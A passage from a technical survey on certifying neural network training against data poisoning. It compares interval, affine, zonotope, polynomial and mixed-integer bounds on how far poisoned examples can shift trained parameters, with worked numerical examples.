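where J is the training loss. The assumptions keep the second term under control. Training converges if the first term is negative, which requires (θ − θ*)∇J(θ) to be positive. For a single θ and a convex loss this is always true away from the optimum, because the gradient points away from θ*. With intervals, it is guaranteed only while the parameter interval does not overlap the set of possible optima. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the algorithm starts to diverge as soon as the parameter interval contains the optimum.

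The one-parameter loss shows what happens at that moment. Let θ lie in [y − 0.1, y + 0.1]. The true product (θ − y)λ(θ − y) is never negative, but interval multiplication gives [−0.01λ, 0.01λ]. While the whole interval for θ lies above y, both limits move down towards y, even though the interval is already widening. Once the interval contains y, the gradient interval includes both positive and negative values, and the limits move apart at every step, so further training no longer brings both closer to the optimum.

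The analysis is a proof sketch for convex losses, and neural networks do not satisfy its assumptions. Also, showing that a condition for convergence fails does not by itself prove divergence. The simpler result about widths is stronger and does not require convexity.

In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues address the problem they analyzed by encoding the subtraction together with the gradient, so that both occurrences of a parameter remain the same variable. They can then check the first term separately for each pair of θ and θ*, and it stays negative. This lets intervals shrink, and Lorenz and colleagues report no divergence in their experiments. Shrinking is still not guaranteed with several parameters, because the method encloses the result in a box after each step.

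### When to stop and how large a step to take

Lorenz and colleagues conclude in *FullCert* that training should use few steps, and that the steps should be small so that the interval does not reach the optimum too early. The first conclusion follows directly from the interval widths, but the second is doubtful.

Suppose that, for the one-parameter loss, the initial interval has its midpoint at distance 1 from y and a radius of 0.01, and that no further poisoning occurs. After t steps with αλ = 0.1, the midpoint is 0.9ᵗ from y and the radius is 0.01 · 1.1ᵗ. Their sum is the largest possible distance from y within the interval. It falls to a minimum of 0.178 after 23 steps, just as the interval reaches y, then rises to about 138 after 100 steps. The right time to stop is therefore close to the step that the convergence analysis identifies.

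Repeating the calculation for other learning rates gives:

| αλ | Best number of steps | Largest distance from the optimum at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 231 | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.020 |

Larger steps do better here. Progress and widening both depend mainly on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so splitting one step into ten smaller ones achieves about the same progress and widening, and only delays the overlap. A single large step with αλ = 1, however, reaches the optimum exactly and only doubles the width. Lorenz and colleagues' experiments fit this better than their advice does, since certified accuracy was slightly higher at a learning rate of 1 than at 0.01. They attribute this to faster convergence, which leaves fewer steps in which over-approximation can accumulate.

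This strategy is limited in a real network because curvature differs between directions, so no single learning rate can make αλ equal to 1 in all of them. Ordinary training also becomes unstable when αλ exceeds 2 in the steepest direction.

Learning-rate decay slows both the widening and the learning, so, like stopping early, it limits the total widening but leaves the model less well trained. If αλ starts at 0.1 and falls by 10% at every step, its sum over all steps is 1. The interval then never grows by more than a factor of 2.7, however long training continues, but the midpoint never gets closer to the optimum than 36% of its initial distance.

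### Growth under clipping

Clipping changes the growth of the interval widths from exponential to linear. Every coordinate of a clipped per-example gradient lies between −κ and κ, and so does the average. The interval for each coordinate of the descent direction is therefore at most 2κ wide, and at a fixed learning rate α, each step adds at most 2ακ to the width of a parameter interval.

This ceiling is a weak guarantee because it holds for any training data. If every gradient coordinate lies between −κ and κ, no parameter can move by more than ακ in one step, so after T steps from a known start, each parameter must lie within ακT of its initial value. An interval that grows by 2ακ at every step gives no more information than this, and a program could compute it without looking at any training examples.

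For a substitution adversary, there is also a minimum. The rule for substitution adds nκ/b to the upper limit of the descent direction and subtracts nκ/b from the lower limit, where n is the number of replaced examples and b the batch size. The remaining terms cannot reduce this gap, because the sum of the b − n largest upper limits is never smaller than the sum of the b − n smallest lower limits. The width of every parameter interval therefore grows by at least

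2αnκ/b

per step, even if the bounds on the clean gradients are perfect. The minimum is a share n/b of the maximum. With 100 replaced examples in a batch of 10,000, each step adds between 1% and 100% of 2ακ.

An attacker can cause the minimum growth in the first step, but true widths need not keep growing at this rate. For the one-parameter loss with identical clean examples that clipping leaves unchanged, contraction eventually balances the attacker's influence and the true width settles at 2nκ/((b − n)λ), while the interval's width keeps growing without limit.

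With a bounded adversary, the widening of a parameter's interval has no minimum. If clipping moves every value in a gradient's interval to the same value, the gradient is known exactly and adds no width. In the running example with κ = 0.5 and one altered copy, the descent direction for v stays within [−0.5, −0.486], so the interval for v widens by only 0.0014 instead of 0.09.

### Batch size and depth

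The one-parameter loss also separates the effects of the other training settings. If the attacker can shift n of the b labels in each batch by up to ν, the interval width after T steps from a known start is

2ν · (n/b) · ((1 + αλ)ᵀ − 1).

The width of the bounds is inversely proportional to the batch size but grows exponentially with the learning rate and the number of steps. With αλ = 0.1, doubling the batch halves the width, but about seven more steps double it again. If the attacker can alter every example, as in *FullCert*, n/b is always 1, so a larger batch does not narrow the bounds.

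For a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger batch also means fewer steps. Batches of 10,000 need a tenth as many steps per pass as batches of 1,000, and this reduction probably matters more than the dilution. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual, as expected from the formula. In their experiments on the electricity data, a higher learning rate made the model train faster and the bounds loosen faster.

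In a network, the ratio of gradient interval width to parameter interval width plays the role of the curvature λ, and depth increases this ratio. With the typical random weights described earlier, interval radii grow about fourfold per layer in both the forward and backward passes, so an extra layer can make the gradient intervals of the first layers roughly sixteen times as wide. As long as the widening per step is small, this reduces the number of useful training steps by about the same factor. The true curvature need not change nearly as much, so most of this reduction comes from over-approximation.

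### Momentum

Many training programs do not subtract the descent direction itself. Momentum keeps a running sum m of past descent directions and subtracts that:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − αm,

with β typically 0.9. Both lines are linear, so interval arithmetic needs no new operations. The limits of m follow from the limits of its old value and of Δ, and the update for θ is the same as before with m in place of Δ.

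Both m and θ depend on the same past gradients, but intervals do not track this shared dependence. Each descent direction eventually contributes 1/(1 − β) times its own width, which is ten times for β = 0.9. A fair comparison with the earlier example therefore uses a tenth of the learning rate, αλ = 0.01. For the one-parameter loss, true differences between runs then shrink in the long run by a factor of about 0.95 per step, while the intervals grow by a factor of about 1.06, the same basic pattern as without momentum.

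### Adam

Adam is harder to bound. It divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)Δ

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)Δ²

θ ← θ − α · m̂/(√ŝ + η).

The hats mark a correction that divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and s by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t, and η is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. A sound version needs three more interval operations:

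- **Square.** If the interval contains zero, the square ranges from 0 to the larger of the two squared limits. Multiplying the interval by itself is not good enough, because [−1, 2] · [−1, 2] = [−2, 4], and a negative lower limit has no square root.
- **Square root.** This function is monotone, so the root of each limit gives the exact range.
- **Division.** If the divisor is positive, the extremes again lie among the four quotients of the limits.

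Division causes the most over-approximation because the numerator and the denominator contain the same gradients. In the first step, m̂ is the gradient and √ŝ is its absolute value, so the quotient is almost exactly 1 or −1. In the running example, the descent direction for v is negative for every allowed attack, so the true quotient is always −1, but interval division gives [−2.57, −0.39].

The bounds are far wider if the gradient interval contains zero. For a first gradient in [−0.1, 0.1], the lower bound on the denominator is 10⁻⁸, so the bound on the quotient's magnitude is 10⁷. With a learning rate of 0.001, a single step would widen the parameter interval by 20,000, although the true change is at most 0.001 in either direction.

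A program can prevent this by also using a limit that holds for any sequence of gradients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the quotient in Adam is never larger in absolute value than

(1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)).

For the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is about 7.3. Cutting the interval off at ±7.3 limits the widening to about 14.5α per step. It also gives finite bounds against a substitution adversary without clipping, which is impossible for plain SGD. But this limit, like the ceiling under clipping, does not depend on the data, so a bound that relies on it at every step gives no information about the particular attack.

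The papers on certified training do not work out these bounds, although Sosnin and colleagues count momentum and Adam within their framework. Their later paper leaves interval division out of its list of operations because division is problematic when the divisor contains zero and their analysis does not need it. *FullCert* gives a rule for division by intervals that exclude zero, but it also uses only the SGD update. Sound bounds for Adam are possible, but the first-step example suggests that plain interval division would give intervals too wide to certify anything.

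## Carrying affine and polynomial expressions through the step

Interval bounds never narrow because interval subtraction treats a parameter and its gradient as unrelated ranges. Affine arithmetic keeps the relation by writing both as formulas in the same unknowns. *Affine Arithmetic* (de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2002) credits Comba and Stolfi with introducing the method in 1993 to handle the dependency problem.

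### Affine forms and zonotopes

An affine form is a centre plus a weighted sum of error symbols:

a = a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₖeₖ.

Each symbol eᵢ stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The interval [0.4, 0.6] becomes 0.5 + 0.1e₁, with its midpoint as the centre and its half-width as the weight. Conversely, the affine form a₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₖeₖ lies within a₀ ± (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|), where the sum in brackets is the form's radius.

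The benefit comes from symbols that occur in several forms. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, give the example

x = 20 − 4e₁ + 2e₃ + 3e₄

y = 10 − 2e₁ + e₂ − e₄.

Taken separately, x lies in [11, 29] and y in [6, 14]. But x reaches 29 only if e₁ = −1 and e₃ = e₄ = 1, and then y lies in [10, 12]. The possible pairs (x, y) fill an octagon inside the rectangle formed by the two intervals.

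Such a set is a zonotope. In general, m affine forms with k shared symbols describe the zonotope

{ c + Ge : every eᵢ in [−1, 1] },

where the vector c holds the centres and the m × k matrix G holds the weights. The columns of G are the generators, and each one is a direction in which the set extends. This is a compact description of a complicated shape. With 100 generators in ten dimensions, a zonotope can have more than a trillion faces, but 1,010 numbers are enough to store it.

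### Exact sums and inexact products

To add two affine forms, we add their centres and their weights, and h − h is exactly zero because every weight cancels. Multiplying by a matrix A and adding b is also exact, and it turns c into Ac + b and G into AG.

Multiplication produces products of symbols, which no affine form can hold. For two forms a and b,

ab = a₀b₀ + Σ (a₀bᵢ + b₀aᵢ)eᵢ + (Σ aᵢeᵢ)(Σ bᵢeᵢ).

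The last term is at most the product of the two radii in absolute value, so affine arithmetic replaces it with that product times a new symbol. This is sound but loses information, because later operations treat the new symbol as independent of the old ones even though it is a function of them.

The relative overestimate from affine arithmetic shrinks quickly as the input ranges narrow. For x(10 − x) with x in [3, 5], the true range is [21, 25]. Interval arithmetic gives [15, 35], which is five times as wide. Affine arithmetic, with x = 4 + e₁, gives 24 + 2e₁ + e₂, or [21, 27], which is 1.5 times as wide. If x lies in [3.9, 4.1], the interval result is still five times as wide as the true range, as Stolfi and de Figueiredo note, but the affine result is only 5% wider.

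Rounding has to be handled differently here than for intervals. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that the weight of a shared symbol cannot be rounded safely in either direction, because any change to it implies a different relation with other quantities. A rigorous program therefore adds up the rounding errors of all the weights and makes the total the weight of a new symbol.

### The running example in affine form

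For a poisoned copy in the two-parameter network, the starting forms are

w = 1 + 0.1e₁, v = 0.5 + 0.1e₂ and x = 1 + 0.1e₃.

The neuron is active for every allowed value, so the ReLU changes nothing. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The hidden value is wx = 1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₃ + 0.01e₄, where e₄ stands for the product of e₁ and e₃.
2. The output is 0.5 + 0.05e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.05e₃ + 0.005e₄ + 0.021e₅.
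3. The loss gradient, 2(output − 1), is −1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.2e₂ + 0.1e₃ + 0.01e₄ + 0.042e₅.
4. The gradient for v is the loss gradient times the hidden value, −1 + 0.2e₂ + 0.042e₅ + 0.095e₆.

In the last step, e₁ enters with weight 0.1 from the loss gradient and −0.1 from the hidden value, so it cancels. The same happens to e₃ and e₄. Intervals do not capture this partial cancellation.

| Gradient for | Interval bound | Affine bound | True range |
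|---|---|---|---|
| v | [−1.636, −0.444] | [−1.337, −0.663] | [−1.249, −0.663] |
| w | [−0.892, −0.197] | [−0.638, −0.362] | [−0.556, −0.362] |

For v, the affine bound is 15% wider than the true range. If all input ranges were ten times narrower, it would be only 2% wider, but the interval bound would become looser relative to the true range.

The example favours affine forms. The gradient for v changes with the hidden value h at the rate 4vh − 2, which is zero only when the output is exactly half the label. Later in training, with v near 0.9, e₁ would keep a weight of 0.16, and interval arithmetic would bound its effect by 0.20. Near the optimum, then, affine forms bound the gradient itself only slightly more tightly than intervals do, and most of their advantage comes from subtracting the gradient from the parameter.

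Affine forms can also do worse than intervals. The affine output range is [0.274, 0.726], while interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0.324, 0.726]. As with Rump's midpoint-radius formula, the affine range is wider because it has to be symmetric around the product of the centres. A program can compute both ranges and use their intersection to estimate remainders. Here that raises the lower limit on the gradient for v from −1.337 to −1.328.

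Now suppose that the attacker alters all four copies. Each copy has its own feature symbol, but these symbols cancel in every gradient, so the average is −1 + 0.2e₂ with a remainder of at most 0.137. The update gives

v = 0.5 + 0.1e₂ − 0.1(−1 + 0.2e₂ ± 0.137) = 0.6 + 0.08e₂ ± 0.0137.

The weight of e₂ falls from 0.1 to 0.08 because a larger v takes a smaller upward step. The width of v falls from 0.2 to 0.187, whereas interval arithmetic gives a width of 0.319.

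| Parameter | Before the step | Interval | Affine | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | [0.400, 0.600] | [0.444, 0.764] | [0.506, 0.694] | [0.510, 0.683] |
| w | [0.900, 1.100] | [0.920, 1.189] | [0.946, 1.154] | [0.949, 1.145] |

The bound for w still widens, from 0.2 to 0.208, although the true range narrows. The remainders of the products add more width than the contraction removes, and the contraction is weaker for w because v is small.

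### The wrapping effect

With several parameters, intervals lose precision even when each variable occurs only once. Take a quadratic loss with three parameters and write u for their deviations from the optimum. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, records how fast each parameter's gradient changes as each parameter moves. Let H have 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 everywhere else, as in linear regression on three standardized features that are strongly correlated. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

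new u₁ = 0.9u₁ − 0.08u₂ − 0.08u₃,

and likewise for u₂ and u₃.

Every step brings any two training runs closer together, by between 2% and 26% depending on the direction in which they differ. But if all three deviations lie in [−r, r], the new u₁ can reach 0.9r + 0.08r + 0.08r = 1.06r. The box grows by 6% per step. (Without regrouping the terms, it would grow by 26%.)

The limit of 1.06r is exact for one step, since the corner with u₁ = r and u₂ = u₃ = −r reaches it. The wrapping effect introduces error at the next step. The true set is now a tilted, flattened cube, but the next bound starts from the box around it, which has new corners that no training run can reach. After 100 steps, the box computed this way has a radius of 339r. The radius of the smallest box around the true set peaks at 1.13r after five steps and falls to 0.18r after 100.

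A zonotope avoids the problem entirely here. The step is a linear map, so it multiplies the generators by I − 0.1H and adds no symbols.

A box shrinks under such a step only if each diagonal entry of H exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Two parameters with a correlation of 0.8 meet this condition, but three with the same pairwise correlation do not. If 101 standardized features all have the same positive pairwise correlation, that correlation must be below 0.01 to meet the condition.

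### Order reduction

Affine forms gain symbols with every training step. In a neural network, each parameter's gradient contains products, so each step adds at least one new symbol per parameter, even if a program merges the remainders from the whole batch. At one symbol per parameter per step, a network with 10,000 parameters has a million symbols after 100 steps, and its affine forms can have up to 10 billion coefficients in total.

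Order reduction limits the growth. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its number of dimensions. To lower it, a program selects some generators, adds up their absolute values in each coordinate, and uses the totals as the weights of fresh symbols, one per coordinate. This encloses part of the zonotope in a box. For instance, the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) describe a diamond of area 8, and the box that replaces it has area 16. *Self-Verified Extension of Affine Arithemtic* describes a common variant that loses some correlation by collecting all remainders in three symbols, one for positive errors, one for negative errors and one for errors of unknown sign.

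The choice of generators and directions strongly affects the bounds. If a program reduces everything to an axis-aligned box after each step, the box grows by 6%, as in the previous example. If it aligns the box with the eigenvectors of H, the directions that the step only stretches or shrinks, the box contracts by 26% in one direction and 2% in the other two. In a neural network these directions change during training, and storing a full set of them for 10,000 parameters takes 100 million numbers.

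### Linear models on uncertain data

Zhu and colleagues combined these parts into a complete training method for linear models, which Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later demonstrated as the system Zorro. Their example is a table of nine people's ages, incomes and savings, in which four records contain ranges or missing values. Savings known to lie between 8,000 and 9,000 become 8,500 + 500e, and a missing value becomes an expression that covers every value it could take.

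Every way of completing the table is a possible world, and each world leads to its own regression model. In one model, savings rise by 98 per year of age, and in another by 84. For a 20-year-old with an income of 90,000, the two models predict savings of about 8,100 and 7,300. Zhu and colleagues compute a zonotope that contains the models from all possible worlds.

They split the weights into three parts,

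θ = θ_R + θ_D + θ_N.

The real part θ_R contains no symbols. The part θ_D uses the same symbols as the data, so it records how the model depends on each uncertain entry. The part θ_N uses fresh symbols for everything else.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty ρ on large weights, shows how the parts evolve. The gradient is (A + ρI)θ − c, where A = XᵀX/N and c = Xᵀy/N for a feature matrix X and labels y. Let A_R and c_R be the values at the centre of the data, and A₁ and c₁ the terms with exactly one symbol. A training step then does the following:

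1. **Real part.** θ_R ← θ_R − α((A_R + ρI)θ_R − c_R). This is ordinary gradient descent on the central data.
2. **Data part.** θ_D ← θ_D − α((A_R + ρI)θ_D + A₁θ_R − c₁). Every term contains one data symbol, so the result is still affine.
3. **Linearization.** The remaining terms contain products of symbols. The method replaces these products with fresh symbols that cover their range.
4. **Order reduction.** The fresh symbols from this step merge with those already in θ_N, so their number stays bounded.

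Intervals would keep widening, but this process can reach a fixed point, where another step leaves θ_R and θ_D unchanged and θ_N covers the same set as before. Zhu and colleagues developed techniques to ensure convergence and derived closed-form solutions, which a program can compute without running the steps. For ridge regression, the first two parts settle at

θ_R = (A_R + ρI)⁻¹c_R and θ_D = (A_R + ρI)⁻¹(c₁ − A₁θ_R).

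The fixed point contains the optimal model for every possible world. Setting the data symbols to the values for one world gives a slice of the zonotope. Gradient descent that starts in this slice stays there and converges to the optimum for that world, so the slice contains the optimum.

A single record with one feature and no penalty is enough to show the numbers. Let the feature be x = 1 + 0.1e₁ and the label y = 1 + 0.1e₂. The formulas give θ_R = 1 and θ_D = −0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂. If θ_N has radius r, the remaining terms in the gradient amount to at most 0.022 + 0.21r. The pull towards the optimum balances them when

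r = 0.022 + 0.21r,

so r = 0.028. The resulting bounds compare as follows:

| Method | Range of the fitted weight |
|---|---|
| True range, y/x | [0.818, 1.222] |
| Affine forms | [0.772, 1.228] |
| Intervals with regrouped terms | [0.669, 1.494] |
| Intervals with ordinary subtraction | No fixed point |

A fixed point exists only if the factor multiplying r (here 0.21) is smaller than the curvature (here 1). If the uncertainty in the feature rose to about 0.41, the factor would reach 1 and r would grow without limit. The true range would still be finite as long as x cannot be zero.

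With several weights, each eigenvector of A_R has its own balance equation. A fixed point exists if, for each equation, the uncertainty in A, summed over all directions that contribute to the equation, is less than the curvature in that equation's direction, and the learning rate is small enough that no step overshoots. The penalty adds ρ to every curvature, so a strong enough penalty always produces a fixed point, but it also moves the model away from the best fit to the data.

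Unlike boxes, the data symbols also keep an example's alteration the same across passes over the data, because each symbol in θ_D has a single value throughout training. Only the remainders in θ_N lose this link between passes.

The method does not apply directly to poisoning. The uncertain entries must be known in advance, and all of them may vary at once, which corresponds to a bounded adversary who can alter every listed entry. The method also requires that the curvature of the loss not depend on the weights, which is not true for a neural network.

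### Keeping the products

Linearization discards how the remainders depend on the data. A polynomial form keeps the products and powers of the symbols instead. For the gradient of v in the running example, write the hidden value as 1 + q, where q = 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₃ + 0.01e₁e₃. The gradient is then exactly

−1 + q² + 0.2e₂(1 + q)².

A range computed from an exact formula can still be loose. Adding up the absolute values of all the terms gives [−1.337, −0.663], the same as the affine bound. Using the fact that q² cannot be negative improves this to [−1.293, −0.663], but the true lower limit is −1.249. Finding the range of a polynomial is itself an optimization problem. Keeping the terms helps mainly in later steps, where they can still cancel.

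The number of terms depends on what is uncertain. In linear regression with label errors only, A is known, so the gradient Aθ − c is linear in the weights and labels together. Affine forms therefore stay exact at every step, and the number of symbols never exceeds the number of uncertain labels. If the attacker may shift every label by up to ν, the zonotope is exactly the reachable parameter set.

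When the features are uncertain, the matrix A contains products of two features, so each step raises the degree of the polynomial by 2. After five steps the degree is 10, and with ten symbols each weight can have up to 184,756 distinct monomials. After ten steps it can have up to 30,045,015.

The degree grows faster for neural networks, because the gradient multiplies parameters with each other. In the two-parameter network, the gradient for v contains the product vw²x², which has degree 5. Substituting the updated parameters into the same formula gives degree 17 after two steps and 53 after three. The degree roughly triples per step, even though the network has only one hidden neuron.

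### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Researchers in reachability analysis, the study of which states a dynamical system can reach, have dealt with the same growth for longer. Sosnin and colleagues note that training is itself a nonlinear dynamical system, with the parameters as its state. A zonotope is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The reachable set of a nonlinear system is usually not convex, so reachability researchers developed curved shapes.

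A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. For the gradient of v, a Taylor model of degree 2 is

−1 + 0.2e₂ + 0.01(e₁ + e₃)² + 0.04e₂(e₁ + e₃), plus a remainder in [−0.017, 0.017].

In the affine form, the remainder was 0.137 on either side. Truncating at a fixed degree stops the number of terms from growing but widens the remainder.

A polynomial zonotope describes several quantities at once by attaching a generator to each monomial. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, give a two-dimensional example:

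x = 4 + 2e₁ + e₂ + 2e₁³e₂ + b₁

y = 4 + 2e₂ + 2e₁³e₂.

The symbols e₁ and e₂ can occur in many terms, and a program tracks them exactly. The symbol b₁ occurs in only one term and holds remainders with little overhead. Each e-symbol has a permanent identifier, so sets computed at different times can share it.

The "sparse" in the title refers to storage. An earlier version reserved space for every monomial up to the chosen degree. By Kochdumper and Althoff's count, it needed 30,045,015 generators to represent a single product of 20 symbols with one raised to the power 10. Their version needs one generator because it stores only the monomials that occur. They also prove that it can represent any bounded polytope and the set described by any Taylor model, and they report a much smaller wrapping effect on four test systems.

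The savings are smaller for training on uncertain features, where most monomials occur. Multiplication also takes many operations, on the order of n³ for one quadratic expression in n dimensions, compared with n⁴ for an earlier format limited to degree 2. With 10,000 parameters, n³ is a trillion, and a training step needs such an expression for every parameter.

None of these curved shapes appears to have been used yet to bound training on poisoned data. Zonotopes have been used only by Zhu and colleagues, for linear models. Their method forms polynomial terms within a step and then linearizes them. Sosnin and colleagues list intervals, polytopes and mixed-integer sets as their domains for neural network parameters.

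*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) both send a zonotope of inputs through a neural network during training. Their goal is a network that behaves well on all those inputs, rather than a bound on the effect of poisoned data. The weights remain ordinary numbers, so the output of each linear layer can be computed exactly, whereas under poisoning every layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values.

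### Where these forms fit badly

ReLU causes no loss of precision for a neuron that is always active or always inactive, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes. For any other neuron, a zonotope encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. If the input a ranges over [−1, 2], the usual lines are 2a/3 and 2(a + 1)/3, so the computed hidden value can be as low as −2/3. CROWN is more flexible because its two lines can have different slopes.

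Backpropagation uses the slope of the ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Any continuous function is off by at least 1/2 on one side of the jump, so neither a higher-degree polynomial nor a narrower input range that still contains zero can reduce the remainder below 1/2. Affine forms thus lose their main advantage, errors that shrink rapidly as the input range narrows. For example, if the derivative arriving at a neuron whose input range contains zero is 2.5 + 0.5e₁, multiplying it by the slope 0.5 + 0.5e₂ in affine arithmetic gives [−0.5, 3], while interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 3].

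The softmax is smooth, so affine forms approximate it well when the bounds on the logits are narrow. For a binary classifier whose logit lies in [−0.5, 0.5], the best linear approximation to the sigmoid has an error of less than 0.001. If the logit lies in [−5, 5], the error reaches 0.13, and the affine form allows probabilities from −0.26 to 1.26. Intersecting this range with the interval bound removes the impossible values, but later operations use the affine form, which still includes them. With many classes, the softmax also requires a sum of exponentials and a division, each with its own remainder.

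Error symbols vary independently, so they cannot encode the limit of n changed examples out of N. Suppose each of three examples can shift the training result along its own axis by up to 1 in either direction, and n = 1. The possible shifts form three crossed line segments. Even their convex hull, an octahedron, is not a zonotope, because it has triangular faces and every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. Giving each example its own symbol produces the full cube, which includes shifts that require changing all three examples.

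Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations between the symbols, can represent the octahedron, but finding the range of even one coordinate then requires solving a linear program.

A cheaper option is to keep affine forms for the parameters and apply the earlier selection rule for bounded changes to the remainders. In the running example, the gradient for v is −1 + 0.2e₂ for every copy, with a remainder of 0.052 for a clean copy and 0.137 for an altered one. With one altered copy, the average remainder is

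(3 · 0.052 + 0.137)/4 = 0.073.

The update then puts v in [0.513, 0.687]. Intervals give [0.457, 0.746], and the true range is [0.514, 0.683]. This combination keeps the link between a parameter and its gradient but loses the link between an altered example and its later appearances. Against a substitution adversary, it can tighten only the bounds on the clean gradients. Clipping those gradients adds two more kinks like the ReLU's.

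## Writing the step as an optimization problem

Methods that use intervals, linear bounds or affine forms process the training step one operation at a time and simplify each result before the next operation. An optimization encoding postpones this simplification. It represents every intermediate quantity as a variable and every operation as a constraint. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values an updated parameter can take under all the constraints. Each quantity keeps the same variable wherever it occurs, so the dependency problem does not arise.

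For the parameter v in the running example, the program is short. Each copy i of the training example has a feature xᵢ, a hidden value hᵢ, an output oᵢ, a loss gradient dᵢ and a gradient gᵢ for v:

hᵢ = ReLU(w · xᵢ)

oᵢ = v · hᵢ

dᵢ = 2(oᵢ − 1)

gᵢ = dᵢ · hᵢ

new v = v − 0.1 · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/4

The starting box adds the constraints 0.9 ≤ w ≤ 1.1 and 0.4 ≤ v ≤ 0.6. For the attacker, each copy gets a binary variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the copy is poisoned and 0 otherwise:

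1 − 0.1sᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 + 0.1sᵢ and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ 1.

Minimizing the new v gives 0.514 and maximizing it gives 0.683, which is the true range. Intervals gave [0.457, 0.746].

The optimization problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP) because it contains integer variables and products of two variables. A product of more than two variables needs helper variables. For example, the gradient for w contains dᵢ · v · xᵢ, so the program defines qᵢ = dᵢ · v and then multiplies qᵢ by xᵢ. Backpropagation through any number of layers can be encoded the same way, and the parameter update is linear. Solving an MIQCP is NP-hard in general.

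### The big-M encoding of the ReLU

The neuron in the running example is always active. For a neuron that may be active or inactive, the program needs a binary variable r that is 1 in the active case and 0 in the inactive case. If a is the neuron's input and z its output, four constraints are enough:

z ≥ a

z ≥ 0

z ≤ a + M(1 − r)

z ≤ Mr

Here M is a constant at least as large as the largest possible absolute value of a. If r = 1, the first and third constraints force z to equal a, and the second then requires a ≥ 0. If r = 0, the second and fourth force z to be 0, and the first then requires a ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining constraint holds automatically because M is large enough.

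The November 2025 preprint of *Abstract Gradient Training* prints the third constraint as z ≤ a − Mr. With r = 1, this contradicts z ≥ a, and with r = 0, the four constraints can hold only if a = 0. The printed constraints would therefore exclude almost every real training run, so bounds computed from them would be unsound.

The variable r also equals the slope of the ReLU, so the backward pass can reuse it.

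### Encoding the attack

For a bounded adversary and labels of 0 or 1, Sosnin and colleagues use the same binary variable for features and label:

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ

yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ y′ᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ

The sᵢ sum to at most n. If sᵢ = 0, the example keeps its original values. If sᵢ = 1, each feature can move by ε and the label can take either value.

An attacker who deletes examples changes the number of gradients in the average, so the update divides by b − Σsᵢ, which is a variable. Multiplying both sides by that number turns the division into products, which an MIQCP allows. To model substitution, the program contains n additional examples with unknown features and labels, and binary variables determine which original examples they replace. The added examples' features must come from a bounded region, which takes the place of clipping.

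The binary variables fix one set of poisoned examples for the whole program. However, a solver that bounds one parameter at a time can find a different set for each parameter, so the resulting box combines different attacks, as it does under the interval rules. Requiring a single set narrows the bounds only if the program also covers several steps or the final predictions.

### Which losses fit

The squared error has a linear gradient and needs no binary variables. The hinge loss is a ReLU applied to 1 − Yo, where o is the output and Y = 2y′ − 1 converts a label of 0 or 1 to −1 or +1. One binary variable r per example encodes the ReLU exactly, and the loss gradient is −Yr.

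Cross-entropy contains exponentials, which an MIQCP cannot represent exactly. Lorenz and colleagues propose enclosing such functions between straight lines. For example, the sigmoid lies between 0.25x + 0.48 and 0.25x + 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Splitting the range into shorter pieces makes the enclosure as tight as desired, but each piece adds binary variables.

### Branch and bound

A solver usually starts by relaxing the program. It lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces each product with linear constraints that enclose it. The optimum of this relaxed program is a sound bound on the original optimum. The solver then splits the problem into branches, for instance by setting r = 0 in one and r = 1 in the other, or by halving the range of a continuous variable. The relaxation is tighter in each branch. The solver discards any branch whose bound is no better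 than the best solution found so far.

If the solver runs out of time, it returns the value of the best solution found and the dual bound, which covers all the remaining branches. A certificate has to use the dual bound, because an unexplored branch may contain a worse attack than any found so far.

### McCormick envelopes

The standard linear enclosure of a product c = ab dates from a 1976 paper by McCormick. Suppose a lies in [a_L, a_U] and b in [b_L, b_U]. Then a − a_L and b − b_L are never negative, and neither is their product. Expanding (a − a_L)(b − b_L) ≥ 0 gives the first of four constraints, and the other pairs of limits give the rest:

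c ≥ a_L b + b_L a − a_L b_L

c ≥ a_U b + b_U a − a_U b_U

c ≤ a_L b + b_U a − a_L b_U

c ≤ a_U b + b_L a − a_U b_L

For w and x in [0.9, 1.1], these constraints put the product at w = x = 1 between 0.99 and 1.01, while its true value is 1. The largest possible error is a quarter of the product of the two widths, here 0.2 · 0.2/4 = 0.01. If both ranges were [0, 2], the error could reach 1, so ranges ten times as wide allow an error 100 times as large.

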